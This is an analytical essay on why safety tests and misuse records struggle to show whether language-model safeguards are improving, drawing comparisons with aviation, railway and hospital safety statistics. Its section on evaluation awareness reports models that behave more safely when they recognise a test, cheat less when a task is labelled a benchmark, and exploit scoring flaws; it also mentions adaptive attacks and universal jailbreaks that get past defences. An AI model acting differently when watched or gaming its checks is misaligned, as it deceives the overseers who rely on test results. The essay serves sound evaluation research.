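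Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but can't say how far below. Improvements below that level can therefore go unnoticed. FAR.AI's bound on the cost of breaking the strongest models depends on the same rule.

The bound is weaker when the grader misses failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a grader caught only about a fifth of the failures of AI agents that handle transactions for customers. If people have confirmed that figure, n tests without a flagged failure show only that the failure rate is below about 15/n. The paper argues that without such a human check, a measured rate of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate.

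Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems that are allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming this rate would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy does not solve the problem. Engineers might test several versions of a program separately and multiply their failure rates, but this works only if the versions fail independently, and checking for independence takes as much testing as the whole system would. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of separate filters also assumes that they fail independently.

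Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should put the chance of another s hours without one at t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer should therefore expect only a 50% chance of another thousand. Good design and experience with similar systems justify more confidence, but they doubted that such evidence could make up for a shortfall of several orders of magnitude.

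Language models are much cheaper to test than aircraft. At the 41 cents per request that FAR.AI paid, the three million clean tests needed to show a failure rate below one in a million would cost about $1.2 million, which a large developer could afford. Showing a rate below one in a billion would cost $1.2 billion. Even in the smaller test, a grader with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 60,000 harmless answers, which people would have to check. The tests must also resemble real use. Attackers search for the one input in a billion that makes a language model fail, which nobody flying an aircraft does, so a clean record on a random sample of requests is weak evidence of how safe the model is against attackers.

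Newer methods estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each request is to produce a bad answer, even if that probability is one in a million, instead of only recording whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues then track how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of requests. They found that the logarithm of this highest probability shrinks towards zero along a power law. For example, if the riskiest of 100 requests had a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 10,000 had 10⁻⁴, a hundredfold increase in requests would have halved the exponent, so the riskiest of a million should have a probability of about 10⁻². Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

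With this method, a developer could show that one model is safer than another even though neither failed any tests. But the forecast assumes that untested requests follow the same pattern as tested ones. Bishop and Bloomfield's model shows how this assumption can be wrong if failures come in clusters, because tests that have found only the common faults reveal little about a separate group of rare ones. The assumption is also wrong when an attacker invents a new kind of jailbreak.

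Testers can also concentrate on requests they already suspect. If a suspicious kind of request makes up 0.1% of use and the model fails on 1% of them, 3,000 tests will produce about 30 failures. A random sample would need three million requests to find as many. The testers can then scale the result down to reflect real use. This method measures known weaknesses with far fewer tests, but it leaves out failures that nobody suspects.

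### Fixed lists and stricter tests

Running a fixed list of attacks takes few resources and gives repeatable results, but developers gradually fix the weaknesses it exposes. Scores then approach 100%, whether or not the model has become safer against new attacks. Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where adaptive attacks usually got past the 12 defences mentioned earlier.

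When a list becomes too easy, a responsible developer replaces it with a harder test. The published results may then get worse even though the model has improved. The attack success rates below are invented.

| Model | Old fixed list | New adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 10% | 60% |
| This year's | 4% | 30% |

If the developer publishes only the result of the current test each year, attack success appears to triple from 10% to 30%. On either test, however, attacks succeed at most half as often against this year's model as against last year's. If the adaptive test instead showed 60% for both models, the developer's repairs would have worked only against known attacks.

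In Anthropic's coding test, for example, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 against the same attacker. But someone who compared Fable 5's June result with the stronger attacker's September result against Fable 5.1 would conclude that the newer model was more than 100 times easier to attack. Such comparisons give developers a reason to keep using easy tests, since a company that switches to a harder one can look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

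### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test is misleading if the model behaves differently in real use. This matters for policy because developers base release decisions partly on test results, as *Evaluation Awareness* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out. IAPS defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to detect when someone is testing it.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

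peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious way to cheat. When the instructions also said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with cheating at 53% instead of 57%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on a wider set of artificial tasks, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. They also concern cheating, so they don't show that models refuse more harmful requests when they suspect a test.

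If models behaved more safely when they recognised a test, measured safety could rise while real safety stayed the same. Suppose a model complies with 10% of the harmful requests it takes to be real, but only 1% of those it recognises as tests. Its measured failure rate would be 10% if it recognised none of the tests, 5.5% if it recognised half, and 1.9% if it recognised 90%. A new version that recognised 90% of tests would look about five times safer than one that recognised none, but users would be no better protected.

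Evidence from OpenAI shows that tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting results in opposite directions. The gaps between test and real behaviour were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose themselves.

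Misunderstandings of this kind could hide real progress. Suppose a model fails in 10% of real situations. It misunderstands the purpose of 10% of tests and fails half of those, so its measured failure rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. Its successor fails in half as many real situations (5%) but misunderstands 20% of tests, so its measured rate is also 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, meaning whether test results hold outside the test. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits meant to provoke bad behaviour. According to Hsu and Arnesen, it has also begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Evaluation awareness probably matters less for filters, which only classify text, than for refusals and agent behaviour.

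### Better tests and their limits

Measuring the effort needed to break a system avoids the ceiling of a fixed list of attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* does this for automated attacks by measuring compute. But the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that the effort also depends on the red-teamers' skill and on which jailbreaks are already public. Having the same team attack the old model again would help, but they would already know its weaknesses. Two teams of similar skill, each starting with a different model, would give a fairer comparison.

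Fresh test sets keep developers from preparing for specific attacks, but a new set may be easier or harder than the last one. Testers can check this by running both sets on at least one unchanged model. New tests may still look artificial. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that prompts written for tests can be narrow or recognisable, and propose using real conversations as well. These are harder for a model to identify as tests, but they rarely contain seriously dangerous requests. If one conversation in 100,000 contained such a request, a million conversations would provide only about ten. Even if the model handled all ten safely, testers could rule out only failure rates above about a quarter, at 95% confidence.

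Rerunning unchanged attacks on old and new models separates changes in the model from changes in the test, but the result still depends on which model the attacks were developed against. Attacks developed against the old model will tend to make the new one look safer than it is, and attacks developed against the new model will do the opposite. For a fair comparison, red-teamers need to put equal effort into developing new attacks against each model, then test each set on the other model. Developers would have to keep old models available, along with the filters that protected them at the time. If an AI grades the answers, people should check a sample from each model separately, because the grader's error rate may differ between models.

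Outsiders can judge such comparisons only if they know how the tests worked. OpenAI proposes that outside testers explain in their reports how they checked for problems that could invalidate a result, such as a model exploiting flaws in the scoring. Access to a company's internal tests would let outsiders look for these problems themselves. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a six-week trial in which its staff will work inside OpenAI and assess how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit by exploiting flaws in a task). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* does not list tests of safeguards against misuse among those to be reviewed.

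## Records of actual harm in other industries and with language models

The tests described so far measure how well safeguards resist attack, but safeguards exist to prevent harm. Public records of harm involving language models are short and patchy. Airlines, railways and hospitals have kept records of harm for decades, and safety researchers in these fields have long asked whether progress has stalled.

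### Air travel since the 1960s

Arnold Barnett, who studies airline safety at MIT, measures the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives his worldwide figures, which the table shows on linear and logarithmic scales.

| Period | Boardings per death | Deaths per 10 million boardings | Fall from previous period | Logarithm of the risk (base 10) |
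|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | 28.6 | – | −5.5 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 13.3 | 15.2 | −5.9 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 7.7 | 5.6 | −6.1 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 3.7 | 4.0 | −6.4 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 1.3 | 2.4 | −6.9 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 0.7 | 0.5 | −7.1 |

The risk kept falling by about 7% a year, roughly halving every decade, so the points lie close to a straight line on the logarithmic scale. On the linear scale, progress seems to have almost stopped, because the first fall was 28 times as large as the last. Barnett rejects the idea of an "irreducible risk level". But the figures track safety over time without measuring effort, so each halving may have taken more effort than the one before.

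More recent figures are consistent with this. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports 60% fewer fatal accidents per departure in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, and a 35% lower rate of all accidents. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, which means the rate fell by about 5% a year.

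A single year's accident count is weak evidence of a change in safety. Airlines had eight fatal accidents in 2025, compared with a five-year average of six. If six is the true average, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of four.

Even in aviation, the numbers depend on the counting rules. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025 and Boeing counted 67. Boeing's summary covers only jets, and it left out the Air India crash, which killed 241 people on board, because its official category was still "unknown or undetermined". IATA points out that its threshold for serious damage, $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, has not risen with inflation since 2005. Less severe damage now counts as an accident, so the accident rate understates how much safety has improved. A language-model test that gets stricter every year understates improvement in the same way.

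### Amalberti's limit

In a 2001 paper on the paradoxes of almost totally safe transport systems, the French safety researcher René Amalberti argued that systems stop getting safer at a risk of around one disaster per ten million operations (10⁻⁷). He thought the methods that had made them so safe, such as more rules and more reporting, would not make them any safer.

Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, argue that a very safe system has few accidents, and those few have little in common, so managers learn little from them. Managers then collect reports of minor incidents, but many of these incidents could never have led to a disaster because other barriers would have stopped them. Staff who know how reliable the barriers are may also take less care.

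Whether aviation has passed Amalberti's limit depends on the unit of measurement. The US figures below come from slides published by NEXTOR (2019), an aviation research consortium.

| Measure | Risk | Safer than 10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|
| World, fatal accidents per flight, 2021–25 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | No |
| World, deaths per boarding, 2018–22 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
| US airlines, death risk per flight, 2007–15 | 0.2 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |
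| US airlines, deaths per boarding, 2007–15 | 0.08 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes |

US airlines are the best evidence against a limit at this level. In 1994–96, shortly before Amalberti's paper, the risk of death was one in 2.2 million boardings. The US regulator, the FAA, set a goal of cutting the fatality rate by 80% by 2007. In 2007–15 the risk was one in 127.2 million boardings, 98% lower. Estimates this low rest on very few accidents, so one bad crash could change them considerably, but it would take many to return the risk to its 1990s level.

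Amalberti has kept the idea of a limit. A chart in a later presentation, *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, has the words "No system beyond this point" near 10⁻⁶, with scheduled flights, nuclear power and European railways among the safest activities. If the limit can be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, per flight or per some other unit, it is hard to tell what would disprove it.

His claim about methods has held up better than his claim about the level. Barnett attributes the progress both to new technology, such as systems that warn pilots of collisions, and to the continued work of trainers, regulators and accident investigators. Each method may well have levelled off while the next one brought further gains. The accident rates alone can't show how much of the progress came from new methods and how much from continued work on existing ones.

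### Limits that people choose

Safety in most industries levels off long before it matches aviation's. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) attributes this mostly to a conscious trade-off between safety and other goals, not to poor tools or incompetent staff.

Their most extreme example is Himalayan mountaineering. Climbers who reach more than three peaks of 8,000 metres have a risk of death above one in 30, and this figure had not changed for more than 50 years. This is a true plateau, but climbers could reduce the risk at any time by choosing lower mountains.

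The risk of a fatal error in surgery was near one in 10,000, compared with close to one in a million for the anaesthesia of healthy patients. Amalberti and colleagues attribute the gap largely to standardisation. Patients accept any qualified anaesthetist, but they often choose a particular surgeon and expect individual skill. The anaesthesia figure also leaves out the sickest patients, which must explain part of the gap.

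They also describe a medical counterpart of over-refusal. Stricter rules on who may give blood cut the risk of passing on HIV and hepatitis tenfold, but blood services had to turn away many donors, which may leave too little blood for injured patients.

A good safety record can make further effort hard to justify. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that US regulators had to weigh the cost of a new airline rule against its benefits, counting about $6.4 million for each life it was expected to save, so a rule that cost $640 million had to save about 100 lives. At the time, no major US airline had had an accident for over a decade, so few new rules could pass, and the FAA had barely managed to justify new limits on pilot fatigue. If safety had levelled off then, the cause would have been the cost-benefit test.

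An AI developer that has seen no serious misuse could reason the same way and stop improving its safeguards. This would be a mistake for rare catastrophes, because a short record without one is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### When fewer reports mean less safety

Dekker and Pitzer (2015) review research on workplace and industrial safety in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* and state that many industries have stopped getting safer. Like Wu and colleagues on language models, they give no figures for this and spend most of the paper explaining it. They argue that counting injuries and rewarding low numbers leads people to hide bad news. Managers then lose the information they need to make work safer, and may come to believe that a disaster can't happen.

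Dekker and Pitzer cite suggestive evidence. In Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, fatalities were higher where reported incidents were lower (r = −0.82). Another study found that passengers faced a higher risk of death on airlines that reported fewer incidents. The Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people after the company had supposedly gone six years without an incident. But Dekker and Pitzer chose to review literature that seemed to support this explanation, and they conclude only that such practices "could be partly responsible".

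Publicity can also reduce reporting. Amalberti and colleagues mention that reports of adverse events fell in Florida after a constitutional amendment opened hospitals' quality records to the public. AI developers have a similar reason to stay quiet, since the US government restricted a model in June 2026 after learning of a single jailbreak. If reporting a weakness can get a product shut down, the number of reported weaknesses may fall only because fewer people report them.

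### Railways and roads

Norwegian railways show how hard it is to measure progress once accidents are rare. According to Elvik and Voll, accidents of all kinds per train-kilometre fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. But in those 50 years there were only 23 fatal train accidents (collisions, derailments and trains hitting objects), and two of them caused 46 of the 81 deaths.

By 2011, the long-term trend implied 0.17 fatal train accidents a year. At that rate, the chance of ten years without one is 18%. If the railways then halved the risk, the chance would rise only to 43%. A decade with zero, one or two fatal accidents would therefore be poor evidence of either improvement or a plateau.

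The risk of collisions between trains fell until about 1980, rose during the 1980s, and then fell sharply. An observer in 1991 could have concluded that progress had ended. But there were so few accidents that some of the rise and fall may have been due to chance.

Road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres fell from about 100 in 1950 to around five, according to The Conversation, whose figures are apparently for Britain. Amalberti and colleagues nevertheless listed road safety among the activities "stuck" at an average level. Both can be true, because Amalberti and colleagues were ranking industries against each other, and an industry can become 20 times safer and keep the same rank. Total deaths could also have stayed level if traffic had grown twentyfold over the same period.

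People can offset a safety gain by changing their behaviour. Elvik and Voll found signs that train drivers had adapted to the backup systems that prevent collisions and had become less reliable at stopping at red signals, the first line of defence. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and programmers may check a model's work less carefully once they know that it usually resists prompt injection. Safety then improves less than tests of the equipment would suggest.

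### Have hospitals stopped getting safer?

In the United States, campaigns for safer hospitals grew after a 1999 report drew attention to deaths from medical error. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan et al., 2010) tested whether the campaigns had worked in ten North Carolina hospitals. Nurses checked a random sample of 2,341 patient records from 2002 to 2007 for signs of possible harm, and two doctors judged each suspected case.

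The hospitals' own reviewers found 25.1 harms per 100 admissions. The rate per patient-day fell by an estimated 1% a year, too little to distinguish from no change. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 6% fall to a 4% rise a year, which compounds to anything from a 27% fall to a 22% rise over the five years from 2002 to 2007.

Reviewers from outside the hospitals found that preventable harms fell by about 8% a year, or about a third over the five years. The decline narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). The study is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it can't rule out a worthwhile one.

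In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), Bates, Levine and colleagues used a similar method on 2018 records from 11 Massachusetts hospitals. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions, according to Agarwala's *Summary of "The Safety of Inpatient Health Care"*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that reviewers judged 23% of the 978 events preventable and nearly a third serious. About 7% of admissions included a preventable event, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The safety of inpatient health care* (2023).

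Depending on which numbers we compare, hospitals have become much more dangerous, stayed the same or become somewhat more dangerous.

| Comparison | Earlier | 2018 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an adverse event, Harvard study published in 1991 | 3.7% | 23.6% | Six times worse |
| Headline figures, North Carolina 2002–07 | 25.1 | 23.6 | Level |
| Events per 100 admissions, North Carolina 2002–07 | 25.1 | 34.8 | 39% worse |

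None of these trends is reliable. The Harvard study used narrower criteria, as Fierce Healthcare points out, so many events that counted in 2018 would not have counted in that study. The second comparison mixes units, because 25.1 is a number of harms and 23.6 is a percentage of patients, some of whom suffered several harms. The third uses the same unit, but the hospitals, patients and reviewers were different.

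Better detection could therefore hide real progress. According to The Hospitalist, several reports show that infections caught in hospital have become less common, which is direct evidence of progress on one kind of harm. Injuries from drugs are harder to measure and track. Improvement is easiest to see where people have concentrated on one well-defined problem, as with language models' protection against biological misuse.

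To settle the dispute, one team of reviewers would need to apply the same criteria to old and new hospital records in random order, without knowing their dates. This is like running the same attacks on old and new models. Even then, the comparison could be skewed if newer records are more complete.

### What carries over to language models

The choice of scale and the counting rules matter as much in these industries as they do for language models, but the comparison is weaker for forecasting. Although Barnett's figures include deliberate attacks, most aviation hazards, such as ice and worn parts, don't adapt to safeguards. Once engineers have solved such a problem, it usually stays solved. Jailbreakers who meet a new filter look for another way in, so steady progress in aviation is no reason to expect the same for language models.

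Aviation's recent record is worse where it has adversaries. In IATA's database, reports of satellite navigation jamming rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of false signals that mislead aircraft about their position rose 193%. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, but attackers clearly still have opportunities.

These industries also count how many times harm could have occurred. IATA can divide 51 accidents by 38.7 million flights, and reviewers of hospital records know how many admissions they examined. The comparable figure for language models would be the number of attempts to misuse them, which nobody knows.

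### Why misuse counts can't show a trend

Public information about the misuse of language models comes mainly from developers' reports of accounts they have banned or activity they have blocked, and from incident databases compiled largely from the news. These records can prove that a kind of misuse happens and show how attackers work, but they are a poor measure of whether safeguards have improved.

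OpenAI's estimate of a tenfold rise in blocked cyber activity, mentioned earlier, is an example. Suppose a developer used to block 9,000 requests a month and now blocks 90,000. The invented figures below illustrate three possible reasons for the increase.

| Situation | Harmful attempts | Share stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Total blocked | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
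| Before | 10,000 | 90% | 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten times more attempts | 100,000 | 90% | 0 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| More attempts and a better filter | 91,000 | 99% | 0 | about 90,000 | 910 |
| Better but much stricter filter | 10,000 | 99% | 80,100 | 90,000 | 100 |

The number of successful attacks could have risen tenfold, stayed about the same or fallen by 90%. The developer can check a sample of blocked requests to see how many were harmless, which would identify the last case. To tell the other two apart, the developer would need to know how many attacks got through, including those it failed to notice.

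Elvik and Voll faced the same problem with Norwegian railways, where reported incidents rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The rise could mean more danger, staff who were more alert and dealt with hazards earlier, or a greater willingness to report. Elvik and Voll took the steep fall in accidents per reported incident until 2007 as a sign of better control. But that ratio would also fall if staff reported more and nothing else changed, and Elvik and Voll call the evidence inconclusive.

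A low count, like the one from Anthropic's review of Fable 5's use, is just as ambiguous, since it can mean either little misuse or poor detection. Incident databases also rely on journalists, who report what is new, so the databases may miss frauds carried out with chatbots once such frauds are common.

The right denominator for incidents is the number of harmful attempts, not total use. If a model's use grows tenfold while incidents double, incidents per conversation fall by 80%. But if nearly all the new users are harmless, we can't infer from this drop whether the safeguards improved.

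Developers could estimate that number by planting test attacks. Suppose red-teamers with ordinary accounts make 1,000 harmful requests over several months and the monitoring system detects 800 of them. If it also detects 8,000 real harmful requests, there were probably about 10,000 real ones. Real attackers may be better at hiding than the red-teamers, so the true number could be higher. Even so, if the red-teamers' methods kept pace with those of real attackers, repeating the exercise every year would show whether detection was improving.

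The amount of harm also depends on what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet. It also found that new tools connecting models to financial services increasingly let the models take actions such as transferring assets. If each successful attack can do more damage, total harm can rise even while the attack success rate falls.

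Experiments with a comparison group avoid some of these problems. The Institute estimates that about 13% of eligible voters used chatbots to research election topics before the UK's 2024 election. It compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot to people who searched the internet themselves, which shows the effect on voters much better than a count of false answers would. Both groups came to believe more accurate information and less misinformation, with almost the same change in each group. Other studies have found larger effects. Nobody could run such an experiment on real attacks.

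### Attackers who move to another model

Even a perfect record of misuse on one model would leave out the attackers who switched to another model. This displacement can make better safeguards look more useful than they are.

Suppose that better safeguards on one model prevent X successful attacks. A share s of the attackers they stop try another model, which helps them with probability q, and each success there does a fraction v as much harm as before. The harm prevented overall, measured in attacks on the first model, is

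X · (1 − s·q·v).

The table uses invented figures for a developer that cuts successful attacks from 500 to 50, so that X = 450.

| Attackers who switch (s) | Chance that the other model helps (q) | Harm per success (v) | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 450 |
| Half | 80% | 50% | 360 |
| All | 80% | 50% | 270 |
| All | 100% | 90% | 45 |

The developer's own records would look the same in every row. In the last row, the developer has cut successful attacks on its model by 90%, but the harm those attackers do has fallen by only 9%.

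For open-weight models, q is close to one because attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards. The size of v depends on the harm. Someone who wants a convincing fraudulent email can probably get one from an old model, so displacement may cancel most of the benefit. But switching to a weaker model doesn't help with a task that only the newest models can do.

Leading models differ widely in robustness, so an attacker may find a less protected model of similar ability. Even the most dangerous kinds of misuse can then move to that model.

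### Buying time

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards on leading models won't prevent all misuse. The cost of developing a model with a given ability falls quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and some won't add safeguards. The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models are still valuable because they delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to obtain. During this interval, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", people can put the ability to good use, governments can strengthen their rules, and society can prepare for attacks.

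The Institute's figures give a rough idea of how long this might be. In 2025, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The four-month figure comes from a set of standard benchmarks. The eight-month figure, which the Institute treats as an upper bound, comes from tests of how long a task a model can complete. The gap narrowed for a year and a half before January 2025, and after that the trend depended on the test.

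The Institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. If open models follow the same path four to eight months later, they can complete tasks 50% to 70% as long as those the leading models can. Defenders who use the best models would then have an advantage over attackers who have to rely on open ones, and each new generation would renew it.

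The buffer lasts only seven hours against an expert who can find a universal jailbreak in that time, while a novice may have to wait for an open model. The buffer also ends as soon as any company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, so no developer can create one alone.

Delay prevents harm only if attackers give up or defenders use the time. Suppose safeguards delay 540 attacks by six months, and all the attackers wait for an open model. If nothing else changes, all 540 attacks still happen. But if defenders use those months to fix the weaknesses that half of the attacks rely on, 270 fail.

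In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults before attackers exploit them, though many organisations install updates slowly. Preparing for a biological attack, such as by developing and stockpiling vaccines, may take years, so a delay of a few months would help much less. But if the safeguards also lead some attackers to give up, the delay does some good even if defenders don't use it to prepare.

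### How to tell which effect is larger

Displacement and the adaptation buffer can both be real, and their relative importance probably differs between kinds of harm. Measuring that importance requires records that cover all models, including records from the victims' side. The table lists what to look for after a leading developer strengthens its safeguards.

| Evidence | If displacement dominates | If safeguards buy useful time |
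|---|---|---|
| Harm that victims report, whichever model attackers used | Hardly changes | Falls or grows more slowly, at least until open models catch up |
| Share of investigated cases that involve other models | Rises within weeks | Rises only after months |
| Price criminals pay for access to a jailbroken leading model | Stays close to the cost of running an open model | Rises well above it |
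| Weaknesses repaired before open models can exploit them | Few | Many |

Harm has many causes, so comparing its level before and after a developer strengthens its safeguards could mislead. If the developer strengthens them against one kind of misuse but not another, investigators can compare the two. Suppose reported break-ins fall by 10% while reported fraud, which the new safeguards don't cover, rises by 20%. If the two had been moving together before, the safeguards probably helped. Investigators would also have to record which model an attacker used, but they often can't determine this.

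The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was an unplanned experiment of this kind. Nobody could use the model for more than two weeks, so anyone misusing it had to stop or switch to another model. Other developers could estimate how many attackers switched by comparing the number of harmful cyber requests they detected before, during and after the suspension. The effect may be too small to detect, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few attackers could have come to rely on it. A longer withdrawal of an established model would be more informative if competing developers shared their records.
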